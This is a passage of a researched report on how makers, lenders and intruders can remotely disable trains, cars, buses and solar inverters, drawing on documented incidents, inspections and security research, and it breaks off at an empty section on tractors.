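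They copied the software from the trains' control computers and worked out its logic from the machine code. In December 2023 they presented the results at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Hamburg. On some trains, the software disabled the drive after the train had stood more or less still for ten days, as it would during a long overhaul. On others, it compared the train's GPS position with the coordinates of workshops run by Newag's competitors. They also found a version that reacted when somebody replaced a component, and a fake compressor fault set to appear after a certain date. Pressing an undocumented sequence of buttons in the driver's cab could release the lock. By the time of the presentation, the three had examined about thirty trains from several operators, and most contained code of this kind.

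Newag denies putting any such locks in its trains and has suggested that somebody else tampered with the software. It sued the researchers and SPS for copyright infringement and unfair competition. The case was still open when the researchers spoke at the same conference a year later, in December 2024.

The evidence that the locks existed is strong, because three named people described them publicly and in detail, under threat of a lawsuit. It is for the courts to decide who wrote them, but an outsider would have had to plant the code on several railways' trains and would have had no obvious reason to single out the workshops that compete with Newag.

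Nobody sent a signal to stop the trains, so they would still have stopped at SPS if Lower Silesian Railways had cut every wireless connection on them. Monitoring the messages that reach a machine will not reveal a shutdown condition that was already in its software at delivery. Finding one requires reading the code, which here took specialists weeks of work on a handful of trains, and they started only because the trains had already failed.

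### Locks for unpaid debts

Lenders have probably disabled more vehicles than all makers combined, and they do so openly. In the United States they usually use a starter interrupt device, a small box with a GPS receiver and a mobile connection that is wired into the ignition. In 2014 the New York Times estimated that about two million American vehicles carried one. Borrowers agree to the device in the loan contract, and lenders argue that they would not make the loan without it.

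That argument has some force, because a lender who can find and stop a car loses less when a borrower defaults. But a mother in Las Vegas told the newspaper that she could not drive her feverish daughter to hospital because her car had been disabled when she was three days behind on her payments. Some borrowers said their cars had shut down while idling or on the road, although device makers say their products only prevent the engine from starting.

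The lock also depends on the lender's records being right. In August 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator for consumer lending, sued USASF Servicing, a company that collected car loans in the southeastern states. The Bureau alleged that USASF had disabled cars about 7,500 times when the borrowers were not in default or were already in touch with it about a payment, and had wrongly sounded late-payment warnings more than 71,000 times. The commands all came from an authorised user, and the devices worked as designed. The figures are allegations, but they rest on access to the company's files, which nobody has had in the Deye case.

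Carmakers could do the same without the extra box. In 2021 Ford applied for a patent on a system that would enforce a car loan in steps. It would first switch off conveniences such as the air conditioning, then lock the driver out. A self-driving car might also drive itself to the repossession agency. When the application became public in 2023, Ford said it had no plans to build the system.

Some makers of construction machinery also act as lenders. Zoomlion, a Chinese company, sells concrete pump trucks on instalments and builds a GPS terminal and a controller into them so that it can lock a truck if the buyer stops paying. The details are public because China's Supreme People's Court chose a case about these trucks as a guide for lower courts. The defendant, Xu Qiang, had used a GPS jammer to unlock five trucks for the people who ran them, and was sentenced to two and a half years in prison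 for damaging a computer system. The judgment is good evidence that Zoomlion could lock the trucks and that a customer could get round the lock with a cheap device.

### When the signal disappears

A maker can have a machine lock itself whenever it loses contact, so that a thief gains nothing by jamming the signal. But this also strands the owner if the signal fails for any other reason, which may be what happened to Porsche owners in Russia.

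In late November 2025 Russian media reported that hundreds of Porsches would not start or had cut out. Rolf, a large Russian dealer group, traced the trouble to the Vehicle Tracking System, a factory-fitted anti-theft unit with a satellite link. Rolf said the units had lost their connection and had immobilised the engines as they would after a theft. Cars of various models going back to 2013 were at risk. Some owners got their cars running again by resetting or disconnecting the unit. Others left the battery disconnected for up to ten hours.

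A representative of Rolf thought that somebody might have disabled the cars deliberately, but offered no evidence. The suspicion is understandable because Porsche had stopped delivering cars to Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. More ordinary causes are also possible. A tracking service needs working servers, valid contracts and a clear signal. A company that has left a country has little reason to maintain the servers and contracts, and Russia's own jamming of satellite navigation often disrupts the signal. The public evidence comes mainly from one dealer group and from owners' accounts, and it is not enough to tell sabotage from neglect. Either way, the cars depended on a service that Porsche no longer had much commercial interest in maintaining.

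### Updates that went wrong

Makers also disable their own customers' machines by accident, through faulty updates. Carmakers have usually admitted these faults quickly, so the evidence is often better than it is for deliberate locks.

In an early case, in January 2019, an electric SUV from the Chinese maker NIO began installing an update in heavy traffic on Chang'an Avenue in central Beijing. It stood there for more than an hour with dark screens and windows that would not open, while police officers gathered round it. NIO said someone in the car had confirmed the installation. The software was fine, but the car should not have offered to install it in traffic.

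Rivian, an American maker of electric pickups and SUVs, made a more serious mistake on 13 November 2023. It sent out version 2023.42 of its software, and vehicles that installed it lost their central screen and the display behind the steering wheel. They could still drive, but the driver could not see the speed, and restarting the vehicle did not help. Wassym Bensaid, Rivian's head of software, wrote on Reddit that evening that somebody had made a "fat finger" error and sent out the wrong build, with the wrong security certificates.

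Rivian cancelled the release after it had reportedly affected about 3% of the fleet. The first news of the problem came within hours, but owners waited days for a solution. Bensaid warned that some vehicles might need a physical repair.

Rivian's error happened after the programmers had finished, when somebody released the wrong build, so testing the right one thoroughly could not have prevented it. A second person checking the release might have caught the error, as might a system in the vehicle that tested the new software before replacing the old. Rivian stopped the update before most vehicles had installed it, which limited the damage.

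Inverters can fail in the same way, usually with less publicity. In April 2026 the owner of an 8-kilowatt Deye inverter reported that an unrequested update from Deye had left it with a communication error. Switching off the panels, the battery and the grid supply for several minutes did not clear the error, and the owner had to send Deye's support staff the serial number and photographs of the screen.

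The most dangerous of these failures happened one weekend in October 2025, when owners of the Jeep Wrangler 4xe, a plug-in hybrid, installed an over-the-air update and then lost power while driving. Some were driving slowly near home, but others reported losing power on motorways, where this can cause a serious crash. Stellantis, which owns Jeep, withdrew the update and sent out a corrected one the same weekend. On an enthusiasts' forum, Jeep's representatives told owners who had not yet installed the faulty version to ignore the prompt.

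Jeep's repair was much faster than Rivian's, but its fault was worse because it appeared later. A Rivian with a black screen is obviously broken before it leaves the driveway, whereas the Jeeps finished the update, started normally and failed on the road. A staged rollout protects the rest of the fleet only if the first cars fail before the maker updates the next group. A maker that waits a few hours between groups would catch a fault like Rivian's but could easily miss one like Jeep's.

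Owners who installed the update promptly that weekend, as carmakers and security experts ask them to, lost power, while those who put it off were safe. An owner who remembers that may well postpone the next update, even if it fixes a security flaw that attackers already know about.

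## What have inspections found inside imported inverters and electric buses?

In most of these shutdowns, the signal came through a connection that the owner knew about or could have looked up. In May 2025 Reuters reported that some Chinese equipment on Western power grids contained undocumented communication devices, which are radios or modems that the product documents do not mention. These worry grid operators more than ordinary modems do, because operators cannot block or monitor a connection they don't know about.

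### The Reuters report

Sarah McFarlane's Reuters story, republished by the South African site TechCentral, relies on two people who had no permission to speak to the press and refused to be named. They said that US experts who take grid equipment apart to look for security problems had found unlisted communication devices in some Chinese solar inverters. One of them said that such devices, including cellular radios, had also been found over the previous nine months in some batteries from several Chinese suppliers.

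Reuters reported cellular radios only in the batteries, citing only this one person, and did not say what kind of device the experts found in the inverters. The sources refused to name any manufacturer or say how many devices were found, and Reuters could not determine how many inverters and batteries the experts had opened. It is therefore unclear whether the problem was limited to one product or common across the industry.

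Both sources thought the consequences could be catastrophic. Utilities typically use firewalls to stop their inverters from communicating directly with China, but a radio inside the inverter could bypass the firewall by sending messages over a mobile network instead of the utility's own. One source called this "a built-in way to physically destroy the grid." That claim goes well beyond the discovery, because the story does not say whether these radios could reach the part that controls the power, or whether any of them had ever sent a message.

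China's embassy in Washington replied that it opposed stretching the idea of national security and "smearing China's infrastructure achievements". Huawei, the world's largest inverter supplier, declined to comment. It had left the US inverter market in 2019. The story named no manufacturer, so no company could check the claim against its own products or offer much more than a general denial.

The US Energy Department neither confirmed nor denied the discoveries. Its spokesman told Reuters that it was hard to get manufacturers to disclose and document what their products can do, and that undisclosed functions might not be malicious.

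Two days after the story appeared, the security expert Bruce Schneier criticised it on his blog as "short on fact and long on innuendo" and asked for more details and credible named sources (Schneier 2025, *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*). The missing details are a bigger problem than the unnamed sources, because people who inspect equipment for a government often have good reasons to stay anonymous. A single model number would have let any competent laboratory buy the same inverter and open it.

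### Ordinary reasons for an unlisted radio

Clive Robinson, a commenter on Schneier's blog, offered an innocent explanation for undocumented radios. Manufacturers save money by using the same chip in many products, and one chip can contain several kinds of radio. A company that uses only one of them may list only that one, so an inspector would then find a radio missing from the manual even though nobody had tried to hide it.

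This explains a spare Bluetooth or Wi-Fi function better than a cellular radio, which costs more and needs an antenna and a mobile network subscription to work. A battery maker might still want one, for example to check whether a customer has kept to the warranty terms. Another commenter pointed out that a cellular radio in the United States would have to use a network there, whose operator could see that it was communicating. Network records would be a good way to test the more alarming reading of the story, but neither Reuters nor its sources mentioned any.

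A radio that is there for an innocent reason could still pose a risk, because a later software update could start using it if it has an antenna and a working subscription.

### What the Energy Department found

The department's national laboratories later inspected about 30 inverters. The resulting analysis, dated 20 January 2026, was sent to some energy companies but not published, and is publicly known through journalists who saw a copy. Groom reported for Reuters that the department found "no definitive evidence of intentionally introduced malicious wireless functionality in inverters examined."

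In two of the inverters, the communications inspectors observed did not match the official documents. The department judged both mismatches non-malicious and unintentional. pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026) gives a likely reason close to Robinson's, which is that the "as built" documents supplied with an installation often list only the activated communication features. The department advised owners to check for themselves which features their inverters have and to turn off those they don't need.

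So Reuters' claim that some Chinese inverters can communicate in ways their documents don't mention looks plausible. No public evidence supports the suggestion that somebody put the devices there to attack the grid. It is unclear whether the two mismatched inverters were among those Reuters' sources described.

Neither press account of the analysis names the makers or models, explains how the department chose the inverters, or gives any result for batteries, the only products in which Reuters' source had specifically mentioned cellular radios. The sample was also small. If one inverter in ten had a malicious radio and inspectors could always recognise one, they would find none in a random sample of 30 about 4% of the time. If one in a hundred had one, they would find none about 74% of the time. The result is therefore much stronger evidence against a widespread practice than against a rare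 one, and hardly any evidence against a device planted in equipment for a particular customer.

Another US agency, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railway safety, gave a different impression in the same month. On 29 January it warned railways about unexplained communication devices in inverters and batteries. Railways use these to power level crossings, signals and hazard detectors where there is no grid connection. The FRA's *Railroad Operating Technology Cybersecurity Safety Alert 2026-01* (2026) described the press reports as "corroborated by a U.S. Department of Energy report".

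The report the alert cites is about battery storage and dates from November 2024, six months before the Reuters story. It could contain a separate finding of the same kind, but it cannot have been a check on the story. The alert does not mention the analysis that the Energy Department had finished nine days earlier, in which the department's own inspectors found much less than the story had reported. Readers who saw only the alert would probably have concluded that the department had confirmed the story.

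A similar confusion arose in Europe in May 2025. Days after the Reuters story, the trade association SolarPower Europe called for strict EU cybersecurity rules, citing undocumented components in energy equipment imported into Denmark. pv magazine reports that in early June the Danish trade group Green Power Denmark ruled out any link with the American inverters. The Danish investigation concerned energy technology outside the solar sector, so it is not evidence about inverters.

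### Ruter's buses in the mountain

Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and the surrounding region of Akershus, published far more about its own inspection than the Energy Department did. It has more than 100 Yutong buses. In 2025 it took a new Yutong bus and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL into a mine at Sandvika, near Oslo. The rock blocked outside signals, so the testers could study the buses' communications without interference. Bus-News reports that the project was called the "Lion Cage" test.

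Ruter tested electric buses to find out whether anyone could use them for surveillance or affect them from a distance. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* says that the cameras have no internet connection and so cannot transmit pictures from the bus.

Yutong had direct access to its bus for over-the-air updates and diagnostics. This access used a Romanian SIM card and included the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that "in theory" the manufacturer could stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive over-the-air updates.

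Companies that sell connected machines across Europe often buy SIM cards in one country and use them in many others, so the Romanian card is probably not suspicious.

Ruter found that the bus could "in theory" be stopped remotely. Its statement does not describe anyone doing so, in the mine or on the road. ScandAsia reports that Yutong has legitimate access to the battery and power systems for maintenance, and that Ruter stressed it had found no evidence of misuse. Some reports omitted these qualifications. The trade site Nordisk Bil, for example, wrote simply that the Yutong bus could be stopped and powered off remotely.

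The comparison with the Dutch bus is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Ruter tested only one bus of each make and the VDL was three years older. The difference between them may be due more to age than to country. Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* notes that Mercedes' new eIntouro coach also takes over-the-air updates. Testing a new European bus with this function would have been more informative, since it could have shown whether its maker also has remote access to the battery.

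The experts also found flaws in a Chinese software update platform whose customers include Yutong. They reported the flaws to the company behind the platform, which has fixed them. Ruter does not describe the flaws, so it is hard to judge how serious they were. But a flaw in an update platform can give an outsider some of the manufacturer's access, so even a bus operator that trusted Yutong completely would have had reason to worry.

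Ruter found that the Yutong bus was simple to protect. Its systems are not closely integrated, and only one route connects the outside world to the functions the bus needs to run. Ruter could therefore isolate the bus, or delay incoming updates and inspect them first, and it has begun to build in such measures. The experts compared today's buses to a car from 2016 and expected later models, with more driver assistance, to be harder to secure.

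### Yutong's reply

Yutong told the newspaper Berliner Zeitung that remote control of its buses was "technically impossible." According to Sustainable Bus, the company said the bus's telematics unit has no physical link to the steering, propulsion or brakes. It also said that updates affect only comfort, display and diagnostic functions, and that it sends them only with the operator's explicit approval. It keeps data from EU vehicles on Amazon servers in Frankfurt.

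Ruter also says that nobody can drive the buses remotely, according to the Associated Press story in Fortune, *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025). Yutong's denial of remote control is consistent with Ruter's findings if "remote control" means steering a bus from China.

Ruter and Yutong disagree about the battery. Someone who can switch off an electric bus's battery can stop the bus without any link to the motor or brakes. Yutong's list of what updates can change does not include the battery and power supply, where Ruter found access. Both statements could be true if the access only lets Yutong read data from the battery system. But then Ruter would have been wrong to say that the manufacturer could stop the bus, and its experts inspected the bus itself. Yutong knows the design best, but it also has a commercial interest in the matter.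 On the public evidence, Ruter's account is more credible.

Yutong's point about approval is harder to assess because its reply does not make clear how approval works. The bus itself may block every update until the operator accepts it, which would give the operator a real veto. Or Yutong's staff may simply ask before sending an update, in which case an intruder on Yutong's servers could send one without asking. Yutong could settle much of the argument by trying, in front of Ruter's experts, to stop a parked bus through the mobile connection.

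### Follow-up inquiries

Denmark had more Yutong buses than Oslo did. Nordisk Bil puts the number at 262 for Movia, the public transport company that serves Copenhagen. Movia reviewed its risk assessments but did not plan to repeat Ruter's test. It told the Associated Press that the Norwegian advisers had presented their findings at a conference and shown that neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of the bus. It also said the advisers thought the problem affected all vehicles with such electronics, not just Chinese ones.

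Movia's summary seems to contradict Ruter's statement, but "take control" may again mean driving the bus. In a paper, the city of Copenhagen (Københavns Kommune) accepts that the Norwegian study showed the manufacturer could in principle deactivate a bus remotely. According to the paper, Denmark's civil protection agency considers the threat of cyber-espionage against the transport sector very high but knows of no specific threat of surveillance or spying from Chinese electric buses.

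In November 2026, EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* reported that a Danish review had found no documented cybersecurity gap specific to China. This is compatible with Ruter's result, since Chinese buses could still have a weakness that buses from other countries share.

The British inquiry has led to stronger claims but less published evidence. Chapman (2026) reported in *HUNDREDS of British buses have Chinese 'kill switch'*, a January article for GB News, that officials at the transport department and the National Cyber Security Centre thought China could shut down buses over the internet. According to *Hundreds of British buses have Chinese ‘kill switch’* (2026), a summary of the British press coverage on the blog benborges.xyz, Britain has about 700 Yutong buses. The summary adds that government experts had no concrete evidence that anyone had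 used the function or could control the buses through their main driving systems.

Ruter described a maintenance connection that could be used to stop buses, whereas the phrase "kill switch" suggests a part designed for that purpose. The British government does not appear to have published its findings, so it is hard to tell whether officials examined a British bus or reasoned from the Norwegian result.

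Singapore's transport authority met Yutong and two other Chinese bus makers, BYD and Zhongtong, to discuss the issue. According to RSIS, the acting transport minister, Jeffrey Siow, told parliament in January 2026 that the authority had begun working with cybersecurity agencies to make over-the-air updates safer. Singapore's own Yutong buses take updates only by cable, which suggests that buyers of Chinese buses can negotiate over the remote channel.

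Norway's transport ministry, Samferdselsdepartementet, has assessed the risk of buses from countries with which Norway has no security cooperation, and has proposed new guidance for buyers. The scrutiny has not obviously hurt Yutong, whose sales abroad rose by over a fifth in 2025, to 17,149 buses. But most of that year had passed before Ruter published its results, so 2026 sales will be better evidence of whether buyers cared.

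### What taking a machine apart can show

Inspectors who open an inverter or a bus can list its radios, check whether they have antennas and SIM cards, and trace what they connect to. With enough time, they can also copy the firmware and work out which commands it accepts. These checks can show that a critical component is reachable from outside, as Ruter showed for the battery of one bus.

Many routine checks rely on the maker being honest. The *Equipment Assessment Guide* (2025) from the Idaho National Laboratory, an Energy Department lab, tells grid companies to inspect their equipment for cellular modems and Wi-Fi access points that the documents don't list, compare the firmware with the vendor's checksums (short numbers that reveal whether a file has changed) and make sure that the device runs only software the vendor has approved. These checks are good at catching tampering after an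 inverter leaves the factory, but they will not catch harmful code that the maker itself wrote and signed.

Intent is even harder to find in hardware, because a technician diagnosing a weak battery and someone trying to stop the bus would use the same SIM card and wires. Code can sometimes reveal intent, as the workshop coordinates in the Polish trains did. Software that hid a radio's activity, or contacted servers with no role in the maker's service, would also be strong evidence of intent. Ruter's statement and the press accounts of the Energy Department's analysis mention no such evidence.

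An inspection also covers only the software installed at the time. If the maker can replace the firmware over the air, the version that inspectors approved may be gone within months. They would have to inspect every update, or at least compare each new version with the last. This is slow, and a large solar operator may have inverters from several makers, each with its own update schedule.

A documented channel may therefore matter more than a hidden one. Someone who wanted to disable a million home inverters through secret radios would have to install the radios, pay for a million mobile connections and hope that nobody opened a unit. The vendor cloud already reaches those inverters, and their owners expect it to. Deye stopped its customers' inverters in 2024 without using secret radios. If an update disabled inverters, the maker could plausibly call it a mistake, because faulty updates have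 happened before.

A hidden radio would matter most at large solar parks and substations, where operators have put the known connection behind a firewall, because it could restore access they believed they had cut off. The Reuters story is therefore worth investigating properly, including for batteries, even though the known connection is the larger problem for most homes and for buses like Ruter's.

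The US government's later case against foreign inverters also relies on ordinary connections. When the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, restricted new foreign models in July 2026, it quoted a national security assessment warning that "remote connectivity" could let foreign firms turn inverters off. The passages quoted in *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (FCC, 2026) do not mention hidden radios. In August the FCC (2026) clarified that it considers an inverter with a wired Ethernet connection the same risk as one with a wireless link.

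## Have intruders taken over these channels?

Intruders have disabled equipment through remote connections several times, but none of the attacks described here stopped a whole country's cars, inverters or tractors. The largest attack disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems. Others damaged the controllers of Polish wind and solar farms and, according to police, disabled more than 100 cars in Texas.

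Security researchers have gained access to far more machines than that. They usually stop after logging in to an account or unlocking a friend's car, so they show that somebody could have sent harmful commands, but not what would have happened next.

### Sabotage at Polish wind and solar farms

On 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, intruders attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. They also attacked a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of the country's national cybersecurity teams, compares the attacks to arson because the intruders set out to destroy equipment and data and did not ask for a ransom.

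A wind or solar farm feeds its power into the grid through a substation, which usually has no staff on site. A controller there reports to the local grid operator and relays the operator's commands. The intruders reached these controllers through each farm's firewall, which was also the gateway for remote maintenance. The gateways accepted logins from the internet with only a password and, at various times, had known security flaws. The intruders erased most of the evidence, so it is unclear exactly how they got in. CERT Polska notes that companies in the industry often use the same accounts and passwords at several sites, so one stolen password may have opened many gateways.

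Many devices behind the gateways still had their default passwords. Most of the farms used Hitachi controllers, and the intruders logged in to these with a default account that could change the firmware. They installed a corrupted version, which made the controllers restart endlessly.

A signature check is meant to prevent this. Three of the four firmware versions on the Hitachi controllers were too old to have one. The fourth had the check, but nobody had turned it on. Turning it on might not have stopped the intruders, because the check had a flaw that Hitachi fixed only in a later version.

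Changing the default password protected some of the computers that display a substation's status. The intruders wiped those that still had the default password. On the others, they tried to break the new password, failed, and left the computers undamaged.

The grid companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms went on generating electricity because the turbines and panels could run without the controllers, which carry messages and commands. CERT Polska thought the intruders had enough access to interrupt generation as well. It calculated that losing all 30 farms at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid at that time, though the amount of lost power a grid can withstand varies with conditions.

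The intruders had to get into each farm's network separately rather than through a maker's cloud. This probably limited how many sites they could reach, although they seem to have automated part of the damage. The attack is therefore only indirect evidence about vendor clouds, where one account can cover thousands of sites.

The corrupted firmware carried a version number that none of the farms used, so the intruders had probably obtained it elsewhere beforehand. At every farm, they also changed communication device settings in ways that would slow repairs. At the large heating plant, security software stopped their data-wiping program after it had started on more than 100 computers. For the manufacturing company, they used a different wiping script, which a language model had probably written.

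CERT Polska found that the intruders' network of hijacked servers and routers largely matched one used by a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, which the FBI links to Russia's security service, the FSB. If that is right, this is the first destructive attack publicly attributed to the group. One of the wiping programs shared some features with the tools of another Russian group, Sandworm, but CERT Polska considered the similarities too general to show that Sandworm took part.

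### From a wind farm to a heating plant

At about seven the same morning, a steam turbine stopped at a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. Contractors were doing maintenance there, so the operators assumed that one of their engineers had made a mistake. They mentioned it to CERT Polska only for information. CERT Polska knew about the other attacks and decided to investigate the stoppage as a possible attack too.

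It took more than three months to work out what had happened. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, traces the attack to a controller at the plant with a built-in cellular modem. The local grid company used the modem to communicate with the plant over a private mobile network closed to the public internet. One of the wind farms had a router on the same private network. The intruders broke into the wind farm from the internet, moved to its router, and crossed the private network to the plant's controller, which still had its default password.

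The intruders used the modem to bypass the plant's firewall, and were already inside when they tried and failed to log in to the firewall itself. Reuters' sources feared something similar in May 2025 when they described cellular radios in Chinese batteries. But this modem was a known part of the plant, installed for an ordinary purpose, and the intruders needed no help from its maker.

The intruders explored the plant's network for about a week. On 29 December they stopped the controllers for the steam turbine and the water treatment system and set passwords that kept the staff from restarting them. The staff began resetting the controllers and reloading their programs from backups while the intruders were still in the network. The outage was short, and no customer lost heat or electricity. The reset erased the controllers' logs, which made the investigation harder.

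CERT Polska believes this was the first real attack to use a private mobile network in this way. The attackers could do this partly because the network let any device on it contact any other. CERT Polska surveyed other Polish organisations with similar networks and found that this setup was common. It believes the setup is also common in many other countries.

Some attacks may have been recorded as ordinary faults, so the total number is uncertain. If the turbine had stopped in a quieter week, the plant might have accepted the operators' first explanation, a contractor's error, and not investigated further.

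Small sites are an obvious first target for intruders because they have the same connections to the grid company as large ones but fewer people looking after them. In November 2026 SektorCERT, a Danish cybersecurity centre, warned that solar installations could give attackers a way into the energy sector and that smaller private ones were especially exposed, according to Evertiq's *Solceller kan bli hackarnas väg in i elnätet* (2026).

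### Viasat's modems and the German wind turbines

The closest thing to a mass shutdown so far happened on 24 February 2022, at about the time Russian troops invaded Ukraine. Intruders disabled 40,000 to 45,000 modems that connected homes and businesses to the internet through KA-SAT, a satellite owned by the American company Viasat. Many went offline within about 45 minutes. Most of the active modems on the affected part of the network in Ukraine stopped working, as did many elsewhere in Europe. The United States and the European Union blamed Russia and said it wanted to disrupt the communications of Ukraine's government and army.

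The German manufacturer Enercon used the same satellite to monitor and control wind turbines. It lost contact with 5,800 of them in Germany and elsewhere in central Europe. The turbines, which had a total capacity of more than 10 gigawatts, kept running in automatic mode. Euronews (2022) reported that Germany's cybersecurity agency expected no effect on grid stability because grid operators had other ways to communicate.

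Enercon had to replace hardware in the turbines to reconnect them. By 19 April, almost eight weeks after they lost their connection, it had restored remote monitoring to just over 95% of them, according to Modern Power Systems' *Enercon turbines disrupted by satellite cyber attack* (2022). Other wind farms switched to mobile connections, but many had no backup when the satellite link failed.

The attackers do not seem to have targeted the turbines. Viasat's security chief, Mark Colaluca, later said Viasat had not known that a large wind farm depended on the service. An owner can therefore lose a remote channel when someone attacks a communications company that neither the owner nor the maker controls.

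Viasat has given two accounts of how the intruders disabled the modems. In its *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), published five weeks after the attack, the company said the intruders had entered through a misconfigured remote-access gateway and then sent legitimate management commands to many modems at once. These commands overwrote data that the modems needed to connect. Viasat said it had no evidence that anyone had used its software distribution process.

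In 2023 Colaluca and an official from the US National Security Agency (NSA) gave a different account at a security conference. The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents* reports that the intruders had reached a server that delivered software updates to the modems and used it to send a data-wiping program. Viasat still did not know how they had first entered the gateway, and had considered whether an insider was involved.

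The later account is probably more accurate, because the investigators had more than a year to work on it. If so, the intruders used an update channel to disable devices across much of Europe, the kind of attack people fear for cars and inverters. If the first account is right, they needed only ordinary management commands. In both accounts, they broke into one company's network and reached tens of thousands of devices from there.

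Viasat said that a factory reset would fully restore the modems, but it had shipped almost 30,000 replacements by the end of March 2022 because this was often quicker than repairing them. The Record reports that thousands never worked again. A company can post a new modem to a customer, but replacing a car's brake controller or an inverter wired into a house would be much harder.

### A dismissed employee in Austin

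An attacker doesn't need a government's resources. In March 2010, police in Austin, Texas, arrested Omar Ramos-Lopez, a 20-year-old whom a car dealership had fired. The dealership could disable its customers' cars through an internet service, much as the lenders do with starter interrupt devices. Police said he had used a former colleague's password to disable the starters of more than 100 cars and set off their horns (Carlton, 2010, *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet*).

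Some owners were stranded at home or at work and had to call tow trucks. Others disconnected their batteries to stop the noise. ITBusiness.ca reports that police identified Ramos-Lopez by matching his internet address to the service's login records. This account comes from the police, who charged him with breach of computer security.

If Ramos-Lopez used a colleague's password, as the police said, cancelling his own account would not have kept him out. Afterwards the dealership gave fewer employees access and planned to reset its passwords whenever someone left. The damage was limited to about a hundred cars because the account covered only one dealership's customers. The service and the devices in the cars worked as designed.

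### Inverter platforms

In a 2024 study of solar equipment, the security company Bitdefender found flaws in the online platforms of Solarman and Deye that gave its researchers access to every account, including the business accounts through which installers control inverters. The study began with a Solarman data logger of the kind that many owners of Deye inverters use. Solarman and Deye fixed the flaws after Bitdefender reported them.

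The equipment connected to Solarman's platform had a total capacity of about 195 gigawatts. Bitdefender seriously exaggerated in describing this as enough to power the whole United States. American electricity demand averages more than 400 gigawatts, and solar panels reach their full output only in strong sunshine. Installers may also use the platform only to monitor some of the equipment. The researchers did not switch off any of it. Still, an intruder could have caused trouble with far less than 195 gigawatts, and the accounts covered more than two million sites.

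In 2025, Forescout, another security company, reported finding 46 new flaws in products from three of the world's ten largest inverter makers: China's Sungrow and Growatt and Germany's SMA. Some would have let an intruder take over customers' accounts or change inverter settings. Others would have let an intruder run commands on a maker's cloud servers, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Flaws in Solar Inverters* (2025). That is potentially worse than taking over accounts, because the servers communicate with every customer's inverter.

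Forescout's chief executive warned that hospitals could lose access to critical equipment and families could go without heating. The study did not test this on inverters in use, and security companies benefit from alarming findings. But the flaws were real enough that the makers have dealt with them since Forescout reported them in late 2024, according to SolarQuotes.

In October 2026, after those repairs, Marlon Starkloff, a researcher at the German company Jakkaru, described a new flaw in iSolarCloud, the platform Sungrow's customers use to manage their systems. An attacker could log in without a valid password, even as an administrator. Guyot (2026), in *Sans mot de passe ni alerte*, reported that the flaw had exposed about 470,000 solar installations in Europe to remote commands. Sungrow urgently fixed the flaw.

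The Polish intruders damaged controllers at about 30 sites after months of apparent preparation. A flaw in one login page could have given someone access to more than 10,000 times as many sites, though most would have been much smaller than a Polish wind farm.

Some exposed systems do not depend on a maker's platform. In the same month, Casey (2026), in *Researchers find almost 8,000 European solar energy systems exposed to internet cyberattacks*, reported that a Dutch team had found commercial solar systems directly reachable from the internet. Some of these systems presumably have good passwords that would stop a stranger from logging in, but a system is safer if strangers cannot reach it at all, even if its password is bad.

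American equipment has had similar problems. In August 2025 the US agency CISA published an advisory about seven inverter models from EG4, the Texas company that had drawn attention to Deye's shutdown of inverters the year before. According to CISA's *EG4 Electronics EG4 Inverters (Update A)*, the inverters could install firmware without checking whether anyone had altered it. An attacker would still have needed to get altered firmware onto the inverter, but would not have needed to steal or forge a signature.

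EG4's online service had also allowed unlimited guesses at the PIN that protects a registered inverter. EG4 fixed this on its servers in April 2025, so owners did not have to do anything. The firmware problem was harder to fix. EG4's plan included new hardware, which it expected to release by mid-October 2025. CISA knew of no attacks that used the flaws and did not say how many inverters were affected.

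### Car portals

Carmakers have made similar mistakes. In June 2024 Sam Curry, an independent security researcher, and four colleagues found a flaw in Kia's website for dealers that gave outsiders a dealer's powers. With only a licence plate number, an outsider could take over a Kia's online account in about 30 seconds, then locate the car, lock or unlock it, and start or stop it. *Hacking Kia*, Curry's account of the flaw, explains that this worked whether or not the owner paid for Kia's connected services, and that the owner received no warning.

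Dark Reading's *Millions of Kia Vehicles Open to Remote Hacks via License Plate* describes a flaw that let researchers take over cars remotely, though what they could do varied considerably by model. On many Kias from before 2020 they could only locate the car, and on some they could do nothing. They tested the full takeover on a rental car. Kia had fixed the flaw by mid-August and confirmed that nobody had exploited it maliciously.

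In November of that year Curry and another researcher, Shubham Shah, tested Subaru's systems. The customer app was well protected, so they looked for websites that Subaru's employees used and found one with a flaw in its login. Through it they could start, stop, lock, unlock and track connected Subarus in the United States, Canada and Japan, and see where a car had been over the previous year, to within five metres. Curry tried the access on his mother's car and, with permission, on a friend's, which he unlocked remotely without the friend receiving a notification. Subaru fixed the flaw within 24 hours of the researchers' report.

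Neither of Curry's accounts describes stopping a car while someone was driving it. The researchers used services that Kia and Subaru offered their customers, whereas the two researchers who took control of a Jeep in 2015 gained much deeper access to the vehicle. Some earlier flaws were closer to remote disablement. About two years before the Kia discovery, Curry and others examined more than a dozen car companies and found flaws that, by their estimate, would have let an attacker locate, unlock and start 15.5 million vehicles or disable their starters.

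These demonstrations also targeted only one car at a time. An attacker could probably have written a program to repeat the steps for thousands of cars, but the company might have noticed the sudden activity and blocked it. Nobody has publicly tested how quickly a carmaker would do this.

Kia and Subaru could fix the mistakes in their websites, but many employees need broad access for their normal work. Curry notes in *Hacking Subaru* that an 18-year-old employee in Texas can look up the billing details of a car in California without setting off any alarm, because this is part of the job. "The whole thing relies on trust," he writes. An intruder using such an employee's account would be hard for the company's systems to distinguish from the employee, at least at first.

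### Tractors

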